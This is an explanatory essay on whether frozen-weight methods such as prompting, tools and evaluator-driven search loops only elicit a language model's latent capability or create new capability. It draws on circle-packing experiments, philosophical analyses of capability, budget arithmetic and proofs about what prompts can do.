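# Whether frozen-weight methods only elicit latent capability or create new capability

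## Frozen weights, search loops and the question they raise

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. Developers often use frozen-weight methods, which are ways to get more out of a trained model without changing its weights. For example, they reword the request, let the model write out its reasoning, connect it to a calculator or a search engine, or run it thousands of times and keep the best result.

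Some researchers hold that frozen-weight methods only bring out abilities that training had already put into the weights. Others conclude that a frozen model combined with a search program can do things the model could not do alone. They point to new mathematical results that frozen models produced inside programs that scored their output and fed the best of it back. Which view is right affects how far a limit on training would also limit what AI systems can do.

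### Weights, training and inference

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Modern models have billions to trillions of weights.

Training starts with random weights. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program then works out, for each weight, which small change would have raised the probability of the token that came next. It makes all these changes together and moves on to more text. This long first phase is called pretraining. In a shorter second phase, called post-training, developers adjust the weights again, either by training on worked examples of good answers (supervised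 fine-tuning) or by rewarding answers that score well (reinforcement learning). After that, the weights stay fixed.

Running the finished model is inference. The user's text, the prompt, goes in. The model returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. The software appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back in, over and over until the answer is complete. If x stands for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

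p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because sampling is random, the same prompt can give a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. With its weights frozen, the model carries nothing over from one run to another unless somebody puts it into the text it reads. A frozen-weight method can therefore change only the input text, the number of tokens and attempts, the choice among the answers, and whatever other software does part of the job.

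### The methods

Prompting changes the wording of the request, or adds instructions and a few solved examples. With written reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, so that each later token depends on the steps already written. Tools are programs, such as a calculator or a web browser, that the model calls and that return their results as text. Stored notes are text from earlier work that the model rereads when needed. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), for instance, describes software that drafts, tests and revises written instructions for a type of task. Across 19 pairings of a model with a test, frozen models given these instructions did on average 36.1 per cent better, in relative terms, than the same models under direct prompting.

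Repeated attempts with selection means prompting the model many times and keeping one answer, such as the most common one or one that passes a check. This is called independent sampling if no attempt uses the results of another. In a search loop, the model proposes candidates, a program called an evaluator scores them automatically, and the high-scoring ones go into the next prompt, so later attempts build on earlier ones.

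Most of these methods need a scaffold, which is ordinary software that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, stores its notes and determines what happens next. The model, scaffold, tools, notes and evaluator together make up a system.

Some methods combine frozen-weight search with training. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) distinguishes search loops that leave the weights unchanged from test-time training, which updates weights while the model works on a problem, and then presents a hybrid. A small model suggests what to try next and learns from the evaluator's scores, while a stronger, frozen model writes the code.

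### Twenty-six circles in a square

A packing problem illustrates the dispute. The task is to place 26 circles of any size inside a 1-by-1 square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Checking an answer takes a few lines of arithmetic, but finding a good one is hard because enlarging or moving one circle changes the space available to the others.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, on this problem. The model wrote Python programs to compute the coordinates. An evaluator ran each program, rejected packings with overlaps and scored the rest by the sum of their radii. In every round the model produced 64 or 512 edited versions of the best program so far. The best new version replaced that program in the next prompt if it scored at least as well, and nothing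 else carried over between rounds.

For comparison, the same frozen model made the same number of attempts, 12,800 per run, but edited the original program every time, so no attempt built on another. Only versions of the loop reached the top score. A single request is equivalent to one of these unconnected attempts, so a model asked once would almost certainly fail too.

According to the prompt, the original program had plateaued at a sum of 2.377. In a separate run that gave each program more time, 14 rounds of 512 attempts raised the sum to about 2.635983 in under five hours on eight graphics processors. This beat the best figure in earlier papers by less than a hundred-millionth, which is mathematically negligible. The much larger climb from 2.377 needs explaining, and human hints do not seem to explain it, because the loop reached the same best score when Beck and colleagues removed the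 starting program and the advice in the prompt, leaving only the evaluator's code and the required form of the answer.

The winning program combines known techniques. It tries 128 starting arrangements, passes each to a standard numerical optimiser from a public library, and then nudges the circles at random to look for further improvements. The model therefore wrote the program but relied on ordinary software for the detailed calculations. The search loop does not always help. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, with a different model, it did no better than independent attempts.

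### Elicitation, creation and a third position

The elicitation view is that frozen-weight methods only elicit latent capability, meaning they get a model to do things it could already do with its present weights but does not do when simply asked. The argument starts from the weights, which amount to a fixed rule for turning input text into probabilities. A frozen-weight method chooses inputs for that rule and selects among its outputs, and neither step adds anything to the rule.

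In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), the machine-learning researcher François Chollet compared a model to a database of millions of small programs learned in training, and a prompt to a search query in that database. Trying different prompts is then like trying different keywords in a search engine. But the database also interpolates between its entries, so a query can return much more than anyone put in. That gives the elicitation view more room for novelty than the word "retrieval" suggests.

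*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, takes a similar view of changes to the weights themselves. It describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours of the pretrained model. The post rejects a blunter claim from earlier research, that training after pretraining mostly teaches style and format, because reinforcement learning can raise scores on hard reasoning tests. It also concedes that the difficult part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Even if further training mostly draws on what is already in the model, a method that leaves the weights unchanged might do more, because a tool or an evaluator can bring in information that a given round of fine-tuning lacks.

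On the creation view, some frozen-weight methods give a system capability that its model did not have. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this view in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They built FunSearch, a search loop around a frozen model, and used it to find record constructions in combinatorics. They argued that beating the best known results on established open problems is a clear sign of discovery rather than retrieval from the training data. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several.

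A result that is new to mathematicians does not settle whether the loop created new capability, since a model can write a sentence nobody has written before without a search loop. The evaluator's contribution gives the creation view stronger support. Running two packing programs shows which one scores higher, and the model could not have read that result in its training data because the programs did not exist until the loop produced them. The next prompt includes the result, and after a dozen rounds the model is editing a program selected through thousands of such measurements.

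A defender of the elicitation view can answer that each edit was still a small step the frozen model was able to take. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas, whose suggestions improve only marginally on what the loop already holds. Both sides can use that description. The elicitation side can say that the loop only combined steps within the model's reach, while the other side can reply that the model may not have been able to reach the finished result without the loop combining them.

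The third position is that the question has no answer until one specifies whose capability is at issue and the budget, meaning the amount of computing, tokens or money allowed for producing an answer. Li and Liu (2026) explain why the budget matters in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model assigns some probability above zero to a great many token sequences, so given endless attempts it would eventually write the winning packing program, along with a vast amount of nonsense. If that were enough for a latent capability, hardly any frozen-weight method could create anything, and the elicitation view would be true by definition.

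Li and Liu therefore count only behaviour that a model can practically produce on a finite budget. Some answers come up on ordinary tries and some only after many. Others lie behind what they call barriers, where success needs a run of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling repeatedly fails to complete. Search can keep those intermediate steps. Their paper concerns post-training, so applying it to frozen models is an extension, but it lists search and tool use among the ways to expand what a model can reach. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly treats know-how as relative to a budget: a system may hold enough information to derive an answer and still need considerable work to produce it.

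It also matters whether the capability in question is the model's or that of a larger system. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that a model alone is only a probability distribution, and that nobody can evaluate it without a prompt and a method for drawing tokens. On that account, every test is a test of some system, and the dispute is over how much to include in it. For example, gpt-oss-20b fell short of the top packing score in 12,800 unconnected attempts, but a system that put the model in a loop reached that score with the same number of attempts. These results don't establish whether the model or the loop deserves the credit.

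The credit may even belong to something outside the running system. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports experiments in which strong models wrote scaffolds that improved weaker models' performance. It attributes the improvement to the stronger model doing the structural reasoning once and leaving the weaker model to handle the rest, so that scaffolding moves reasoning capability around without replacing it. The system has then gained something relative to the weaker model's weights, but perhaps nothing that one of the models involved didn't already have.

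*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) already listed this question as an open problem. When a model learns from instructions, examples or tools during use, it is unclear whether the surrounding procedure revealed a capability or induced one.

### Why it matters for limits on training

A training cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Using one to limit what AI can do assumes that capability is largely settled when training ends. There is evidence for this assumption. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call training computation a good proxy for capability because larger training runs have reliably produced more generally capable models.

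The same paper shows where the assumption could fail. It estimates the "compute-equivalent gain" of published improvements to finished models, meaning how many times more training computation would have improved performance by the same amount. The gain was above 5 for most of the improvements and above 20 for some. Getting a model to reason step by step, which needs no further training, had a gain above 9 on many tests and made each answer about ten times as expensive to produce. These are rough estimates from other researchers' experiments on models from 2023 or earlier, and several of the methods involve some fine-tuning. But the methods cost little compared with a large training run, which few organisations can afford, so many more people could develop them, and a cap on training would not obviously restrict them.

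How worrying that is depends partly on which view is right. If frozen-weight methods only elicit latent capability, the weights limit what the model can do, and careful testing could in principle find most of it before release. But a capability that testers miss may surface years later, when somebody finds a better prompt. If some methods create new capability, testing the model alone cannot be enough, because part of the eventual capability will come from tools and evaluators that do not yet exist. If capability depends on the computation budget, a regulator who counts only training computation misses the computation spent on producing answers. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers would introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous, to leave room for improvements after release.

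## What it means to say a model has a capability

The elicitation view would be true by definition if any chance above zero of writing a text counted as a capability. That chance comes from how a model chooses its next token. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

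with one term in the sum for each token in the vocabulary. Because e raised to any finite power is above zero, every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is a product of such numbers, so every finite text has some chance too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, state this premise in a study of reinforcement learning.

It is nearly true that a model has some chance of writing any given text. Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible, but a developer can turn that off. The argument is weak where it infers from this chance that the model has the capability. *Infinity in computable probability* (2011) proves a version of the old theorem that infinitely many monkeys typing at random will almost certainly produce any chosen text. It adds that a real experiment would very likely fail unless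 the text and the alphabet were quite small.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 1,000-token program is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. That is above zero, so by the nonzero-probability standard UNIFORM can do anything that can be done by producing text. But Harding and Sharadin conclude that it has very few abilities.

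The argument also applies to a network with random starting weights, since such a network gives every text some probability too. It would therefore imply that pretraining only elicited capability that was there before training began, which contradicts the elicitation view's claim that training put the capability there.

### Reliable success and "trying"

Harding and Sharadin build their account from a naive one, on which a model can do a task if it succeeds once. They add a reliability requirement, that the model succeed across a range of suitable questions, because a single success could be a guess. In their running example, Kevin could judge one vase correctly by guessing, even if he can't tell Ming vases from forgeries.

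Saying that a model has a capability also requires distinguishing competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A person who performs worse in dim light has not lost the skill. Likewise, a model can score higher with the same weights when the prompt asks for written reasoning, or when software splits the text into tokens differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show this competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers.

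Together these two requirements lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis. A model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions. A model's background conditions include its prompt and the rule for drawing tokens, just as Kevin's include the lighting and how long he may look. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers already use something like this analysis. Under it, UNIFORM lacks the ability because no conditions make its output reliable.

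They still find it too generous, because reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. BERT, an early language model, similarly scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts failed.

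A model can give the correct answer to a sum without doing any addition. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model writes 57 because it was told to. It could also write 57 by chance if the instruction was to give a random number between 50 and 60.

Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis, on which a model can do a task if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be background conditions in which this conditional reliably holds: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, then the output is correct. "Trying" is shorthand for the if-clause and does not imply that models have intentions.

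An evaluator can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. The output should change only if the change matters to the task. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the request as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to write 57 will still write 57 after the numbers change, and a model picking a random number will probably give a different one when only the wording changes. The evaluator discards answers that fail the test and measures success among the rest, with less confidence if few are left.

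This requirement matters for frozen-weight methods because the orthodox analysis puts no limit on the background conditions, which could include a prompt with the answer pasted into it. A model that only copies a 26-circle packing from its prompt succeeds every time, but it will return 26 circles again if the user asks for 27 without changing the pasted answer.

A search loop falls in between. By the last round, the model is editing a program that earlier attempts found. It may try to improve that program and succeed, but this wouldn't show that it could solve the packing problem from scratch. The perturbation test is also harder to apply here than to sums, because two runs on the same prompt seldom produce the same program. An evaluator would have to compare scores or methods instead of exact outputs. Harding and Sharadin themselves call the test coarse. In translation, for example, almost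 any change to the input matters. More generally, no test of behaviour can separate two explanations that predict the same outputs.

They also discuss a counterexample in which developers have trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt can get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet the ability seems to be gone. One repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they suggest measuring availability by how probable the action is. This brings probability back into the account, now as a matter of degree. A text with a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance is not available in any useful sense. For less extreme odds, availability depends on how many attempts somebody can make.

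### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin count only the network, meaning its architecture and weights, as the model. They treat the prompt, sampling rule, content filters, tools and other scaffolding as background conditions. They call this choice largely conventional and defend it by pointing out that researchers vary the scaffolding when they evaluate a network. Their general rule is to include in the model whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of it. But they concede that when scaffolding becomes especially complex, for instance when software chains many model calls together, it seems appropriate to treat it as a change to the architecture, and so as a new model.

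That concession is enough to change whether a search loop counts as eliciting a capability or creating one. Suppose the circle-packing loop reliably reached the top score that gpt-oss-20b missed in unconnected attempts. If the loop is a background condition, the model reliably succeeds under some conditions, so on the orthodox analysis it had the capability all along and the loop elicited it. If the loop makes a new model, that model has a capability that gpt-oss-20b lacks, and whoever wrote the loop helped create that capability. The measurements are the same in both cases. Harding and Sharadin don't give a threshold for "especially complex", and this loop is rather simple.

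*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that definition, a prompt can never create a capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "inference-time enhancements" for techniques that improve an AI system's performance without changing the underlying model. This usage allows the system to gain a capability that the model lacks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise separates the model from the tools, retrieval software and external memory that help shape a finished product's behaviour.

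*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about analogies in which this boundary mattered. Webb and colleagues had found that models could match average human performance on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall and concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On that view, the interpreter removes an obstacle unrelated to analogy.

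Millière and Rathkopf extend the idea to computation. If a model fails with few reasoning tokens but succeeds with more, they argue that it already had the competence and a bottleneck hid it. They compare it to a student who can't do a problem mentally but solves it with pen and paper. This reading favours the elicitation view, but it relies on their definition of competence as computational capacity under ideal conditions, so much depends on what those conditions include. Pen and paper seem reasonable to include, but if an evaluator and 12,800 connected attempts also count, then every successful search loop reveals a competence the model already had.

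A system can also be less capable than its model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The filtered system cannot produce harmful output, although the model still can.

### Replies and rival accounts

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the conditional analysis. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts parts of it and recommends that evaluators record what identifies the system, such as its architecture, parameters and version, separately from its operational context, which includes tools and the inference budget. Separate records make tests easier to compare, but they don't determine whether to credit a success to the model or to its tools.

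Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, starts from theories of psychological testing. On a causal theory, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the test-taker and causes the scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can show this for language models, because studies of their internal workings have mostly explained narrow behaviours. Freiesleben prefers to define a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to particular tasks. Reasoning, for example, is related to working memory and to continuing number sequences. On this view, talk of capabilities is justified by how well it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

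This gives some reason to doubt the elicitation view. Saying that a capability was "in the weights" sounds like a claim about causes inside the network, and a prompt that works is weak evidence for that. On Freiesleben's account, it would be more sensible to ask whether crediting the model with the capability helps predict its behaviour on related tasks.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that every AI test score presupposes some theory of capability. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, used for many standardised tests, estimates a hidden ability based on which questions the test-taker answered correctly, so two models with the same average can receive different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson also point out that wording, sampling settings and context shift a model's scores systematically. Adding more questions doesn't average out these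 shifts as it would random noise. A score therefore means little unless evaluators report the test conditions with it.

### A definition with four settings

A definition of capability that both sides could use must specify the weights, the scaffold (including its tools, notes and evaluator), the budget and the required reliability. A system with given weights and scaffold is capable of a task if its success rate within the budget meets the required reliability. Success must come from doing the task, not from copying or luck. A claim about "the model alone" is then a claim about the same weights with a minimal scaffold, such as a plain prompt and a rule for sampling tokens.

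The reliability setting can greatly change a result. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In one case, the model solves nine tasks on every attempt. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. If one success is enough, the model scores 90 per cent in both cases. If all four attempts must succeed, it scores zero in the second case.

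An airline's booking assistant should meet the stricter standard. For an open mathematical problem, one success is enough because people can check the result and keep it, so the relevant figure is how often a whole run of the system succeeds. But establishing a general ability to solve packing problems would take success on many of them, not a single record.

Whether a model counts as capable depends just as much on the budget. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in a billion, each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, and the required reliability is 90 per cent. Ten dollars buys 10,000 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 100,000. Ten million dollars buys 10 billion attempts, and the chance rises above 99.99 per cent. (The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.)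 With the same weights, the system goes from incapable to capable when the budget reaches about $2.3 million, enough for 2.3 billion attempts.

The ten-million-dollar verdict also holds only if an automatic evaluator can check the answers. Without one, the correct answer would be among the 10 billion, but nobody would know which it was, because a person checking one answer per second would need more than 300 years to read them all.

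Now suppose the odds are one in a billion because the solution takes three steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the evaluator can recognise each step once the model has completed it. A loop that saves completed steps needs about 3,000 attempts on average, and it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time on the ten-dollar budget. The loop has given the system a capability if we compare it with independent sampling on the same budget, but if independent sampling gets ten million dollars, the loop has made an existing capability far cheaper. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, and an evaluator often cannot recognise a promising half-finished solution.

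*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to changes in the weights. It counts a model as incapable of a problem if its chance of solving it in a single attempt is below 0.023, and as capable if the chance is at least 0.125. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If reinforcement learning raises each step to 70 per cent, the chance becomes 0.168, and the model counts as capable. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, while describing the training as amplifying individual steps. But their thresholds come from budgets of 128 and 8 attempts. The model in their example would have had about a 91 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts before the reinforcement learning.

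The same thing happens with real models. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised a model's single-attempt accuracy on a set of hard graph-colouring problems from 12 to 96 per cent. Given 2,048 attempts at each problem, the model solved all of them both before and after the training.

Repeated failures also have to be interpreted carefully, because they can suggest that a success rate is low without showing that it is zero. Wang and colleagues base their lower threshold on the statistical rule of thumb that if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. In the packing experiment, 12,800 independent attempts failed to reach the top score, which suggests that gpt-oss-20b's chance of reaching it was below about 1 in 4,300 per attempt. The failures don't show how far below that the chance was.

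### Three meanings of "new"

A result can be new to the world, in that nobody had it before. For a record packing, searching the published records mostly settles whether this is so. But even UNIFORM would produce something new in this sense almost every time it ran. Conversely, a model that is bad at long multiplication gains something when somebody connects it to a calculator, even though long multiplication is not new to the world.

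A result can also be beyond the model's direct answers at a given budget. This means the frozen model does not reach it reliably enough with a plain prompt and independent sampling, but a larger system built around the model does on the same budget. The top packing score looks new in this sense at 12,800 attempts. FunSearch's record constructions were new to the world, but showing that they were also beyond the model's direct answers requires a comparison with independent attempts by the same model on an equal budget. Even then, a better prompt or a bigger budget could overturn the finding, so the claim has to specify both.

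Finally, a result can be beyond the system, meaning that the whole system could not reach it reliably within its budget. A system can produce a result that is new in this sense only by luck, because any result it can produce reliably is already within its reach. Reaching such a result reliably requires a change from outside, such as another tool, a better evaluator, a larger budget, advice from a stronger model or different weights.

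Stored results make it hard to say whether a system has gained a capability or had it from the start, because the answer depends on what counts as the system. After a dozen rounds, a search loop has a much better program in its prompt than it started with, and one more request can achieve what a single request at the start could not. If the system is the loop at the start, with all its requests still to make, it could already reach that improvement. If the system is the loop as it is now, with one request left, it has become more capable while its weights stayed the same.

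## What a prompt can and cannot change

Prompting is the frozen-weight method that best fits the elicitation view, because a prompt only changes the text that the model continues and adds no tool, evaluator or extra attempts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) analyzes mathematically how much a prompt can achieve, treating it as evidence about which task the model faces.

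### Prompts as evidence about the task

In this theory a task, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is a rule for producing sequences of tokens, such as a coin with a particular chance of landing heads. Each step of training uses a sequence from a task picked at random, and the model's input never includes the name of the task. The best possible predictor therefore averages over all the tasks, and successful training of a large enough network leads to roughly the same rule:

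P(next token | text so far) = sum over all tasks τ of P(next token | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far)

Here P(next token | text so far, τ) is the correct prediction if the task is τ, and P(τ | text so far) is that task's share of the average. Bayes' rule gives the share:

P(τ | text so far) = P(text so far | τ) × P(τ) ÷ P(text so far)

P(τ) is how often the task came up in training, and P(text so far | τ) is how likely the task is to produce the text. Dividing by P(text so far) makes the shares add up to one. Statisticians call the whole formula a Bayesian mixture.

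Suppose training used only two coins, equally often, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. With no prompt, the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.5. A prompt of three tails has probability 0.8³ = 0.512 under the 20 per cent coin and 0.2³ = 0.008 under the 80 per cent coin. Their shares of the mixture become 64 to 1, and the predicted chance of heads drops to about 0.21. This large change comes only from shifting the mixture towards a coin that was already in it. A coin that was never used in training has P(τ) = 0, so no prompt can raise its share above zero.

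This is the elicitation view in mathematical form, but it holds exactly only for an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that real language models fall short of this ideal because of limited data, limited network size and imperfect training, though they expect better models to come closer.

### Steering a network towards one coin or two

To test the theory, Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) and an LSTM (an older design), on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose bias (its chance of heads) was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For such coins, the ideal mixture reduces to Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after k heads in n flips.

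They then froze the weights and looked for the prompt that would make the networks best predict a coin of bias 0.2. They tried all 64 sequences of six flips, and they also tried soft prompts. A network normally starts by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt skips the tokens and feeds in vectors directly. A program tunes the numbers in those vectors, much as training tunes weights, and the resulting vectors may not match any token.

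A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict the coin as well as someone who knew its bias could. The best text prompt of six flips did worse because, under Laplace's rule, six flips can give a prediction of 0.125 (no heads) or 0.25 (one head) but nothing in between, and each later flip moves the prediction again. In theory, a longer text prompt solves both problems. After 199 heads in 998 flips, the prediction is exactly 0.2, and one more head raises it only to 0.2008.

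The next test used two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence came entirely from one coin, with equal chances of either. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but no prompt made them optimal on either network, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Tuning all the weights did work. LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, also worked on the transformer.

If only these two coins exist, a network that has seen ten heads in a row should give another head a probability of about 0.8, because the sequence almost certainly comes from the 0.8 coin. Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or 0.92, because it allows for coins with even higher biases. A successful prompt would have to put large probabilities on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on any other. Prompting fails because, after k heads in n flips, the probability of a bias τ is proportional to τᵏ(1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which has a single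 peak at k/n. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails puts that peak at 0.5, which is neither coin's bias.

Genewein and colleagues draw two general limits on prompting from the theory. A prompt may fail if the target is multimodal, meaning that several separate tasks must stay possible while those in between are ruled out. It may also fail if the target is a substantially novel task, one that requires behaviour unlike that of any task in the training mixture. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not novel in this sense, because training covered coins with higher and lower biases. Novel tasks are much harder to identify for a large language model, since nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text.

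The limits also have exceptions. If training used only coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal heads and tails leaves both biases possible. The training mixture might also include the task of reading a program at the start of the text and then behaving as it specifies. A prompt could then make the model follow any prediction rule that someone can write as a program. Genewein and colleagues call their version of this construction artificial, but they add that a mixture over programs may better describe the largest models, which could then run complex algorithms supplied in the prompt, including learning algorithms. If following new instructions is one of the trained tasks, the claim that a prompt can only select a trained task rules out very little.

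### What a prompt does inside the network

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reached a similar conclusion from how transformers work internally. In a transformer layer's attention step, the model scores the tokens for relevance to each position in the text, converts the scores into percentages with a softmax, and combines information from the tokens in those proportions.

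Suppose an added prompt takes up 30 per cent of a layer's attention. The user's own text now gets the other 70 per cent, but a word that received twice as much attention as another still receives twice as much. The output of the attention step is 70 per cent of what it was before, plus a contribution from the prompt. So the prompt can push the output in some direction, but unlike a change to the weights, it can't alter the relative attention the layer gives to the user's words.

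Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and soft prompts can elicit skills a model learned in pretraining, and combine them to solve some related tasks, but can't teach it a completely new task. They conclude the same about prefix-tuning, a stronger method that inserts tuned vectors at every layer. Fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn the new task, so the limit doesn't come from having too few parameters to adjust.

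This argument is strongest for a single layer. In a deep network, a shift at one layer changes the next layer's input, and many shifts can add up. The claim about novel tasks that require new attention patterns has also softened, from "cannot" learn them in the 2023 abstract to "may not be able to" in the 2024 version, as quoted by Genewein and colleagues.

### Proofs that a prompt can do almost anything

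*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) proves that prefix-tuning a single frozen attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. This theorem, like several others, seems to contradict the earlier argument, but the two are compatible because the proof uses frozen weights chosen for the purpose, while the earlier argument applies to weights that are already fixed.

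*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer in which the prompt selects the function to carry out. The proof considers all functions that don't change too steeply. Rounding inputs and outputs to a grid leaves a finite number of possible functions, which can be numbered. The transformer can carry out every function on this list, and the prompt encodes the number of the one required. If training ever produced such a network, prompting it would be pure elicitation, since every function on the list would already be in the weights.

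*Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) is harder to fit into the elicitation view. It proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program, and the transformer as the computer running it. A laptop's processor doesn't contain tax software before someone installs it, and by the same reasoning, much of the capability here comes from the prompt.

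Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further and do without training altogether. They start from an old statistical method for estimating a function from samples, meaning points x₁, x₂, … at which somebody has measured the values y₁, y₂, …. The estimate at a new point x is an average of the measured values in which nearby points count for more:

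estimate at x = (k₁y₁ + k₂y₂ + …) ÷ (k₁ + k₂ + …), where kᵢ = e^(−dᵢ² ÷ 2h²)

Here dᵢ is the distance from x to xᵢ, and h sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. Attention also takes an average with exponential factors. Hsu and Lai therefore solve linear equations to find a soft prompt, with one vector per sample, that makes the attention factors match the kᵢ. They prove that this works for almost every network with one attention layer and random weights, and that the approximation improves as the prompt gets longer.

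The random weights contain no information about the function. All of it comes from the prompt, and the network only does the averaging. Genewein and colleagues similarly found that a soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict coin flips almost as well as possible. Its predictions got worse quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used to tune the prompt, and the method barely worked on an untrained LSTM. Still, these results refute the blanket claim that a prompt can only bring out what training put in.

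### Why the proofs say little about ordinary text

These theorems do not describe the situation of someone typing a request to a chatbot. Most of them rely on weights that a mathematician designed, and there is no guarantee that training would find similar ones. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one such construction would need a prompt of length greater than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise just two input-output pairs. By comparison, the universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

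Hsu and Lai avoid special weights, but their prompts consist of real-valued vectors, and computing those vectors takes access to the network's weights and samples of the function. A text prompt has far fewer possible settings. In an example from Petrov and colleagues, a vocabulary of ten tokens allows only ten one-token prompts, but there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. These prompts can select at most ten of those assignments, while a single real-valued vector can select any of them in a suitably constructed network. In practice, when Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. An incomplete search over single real-valued vectors found 46,812.

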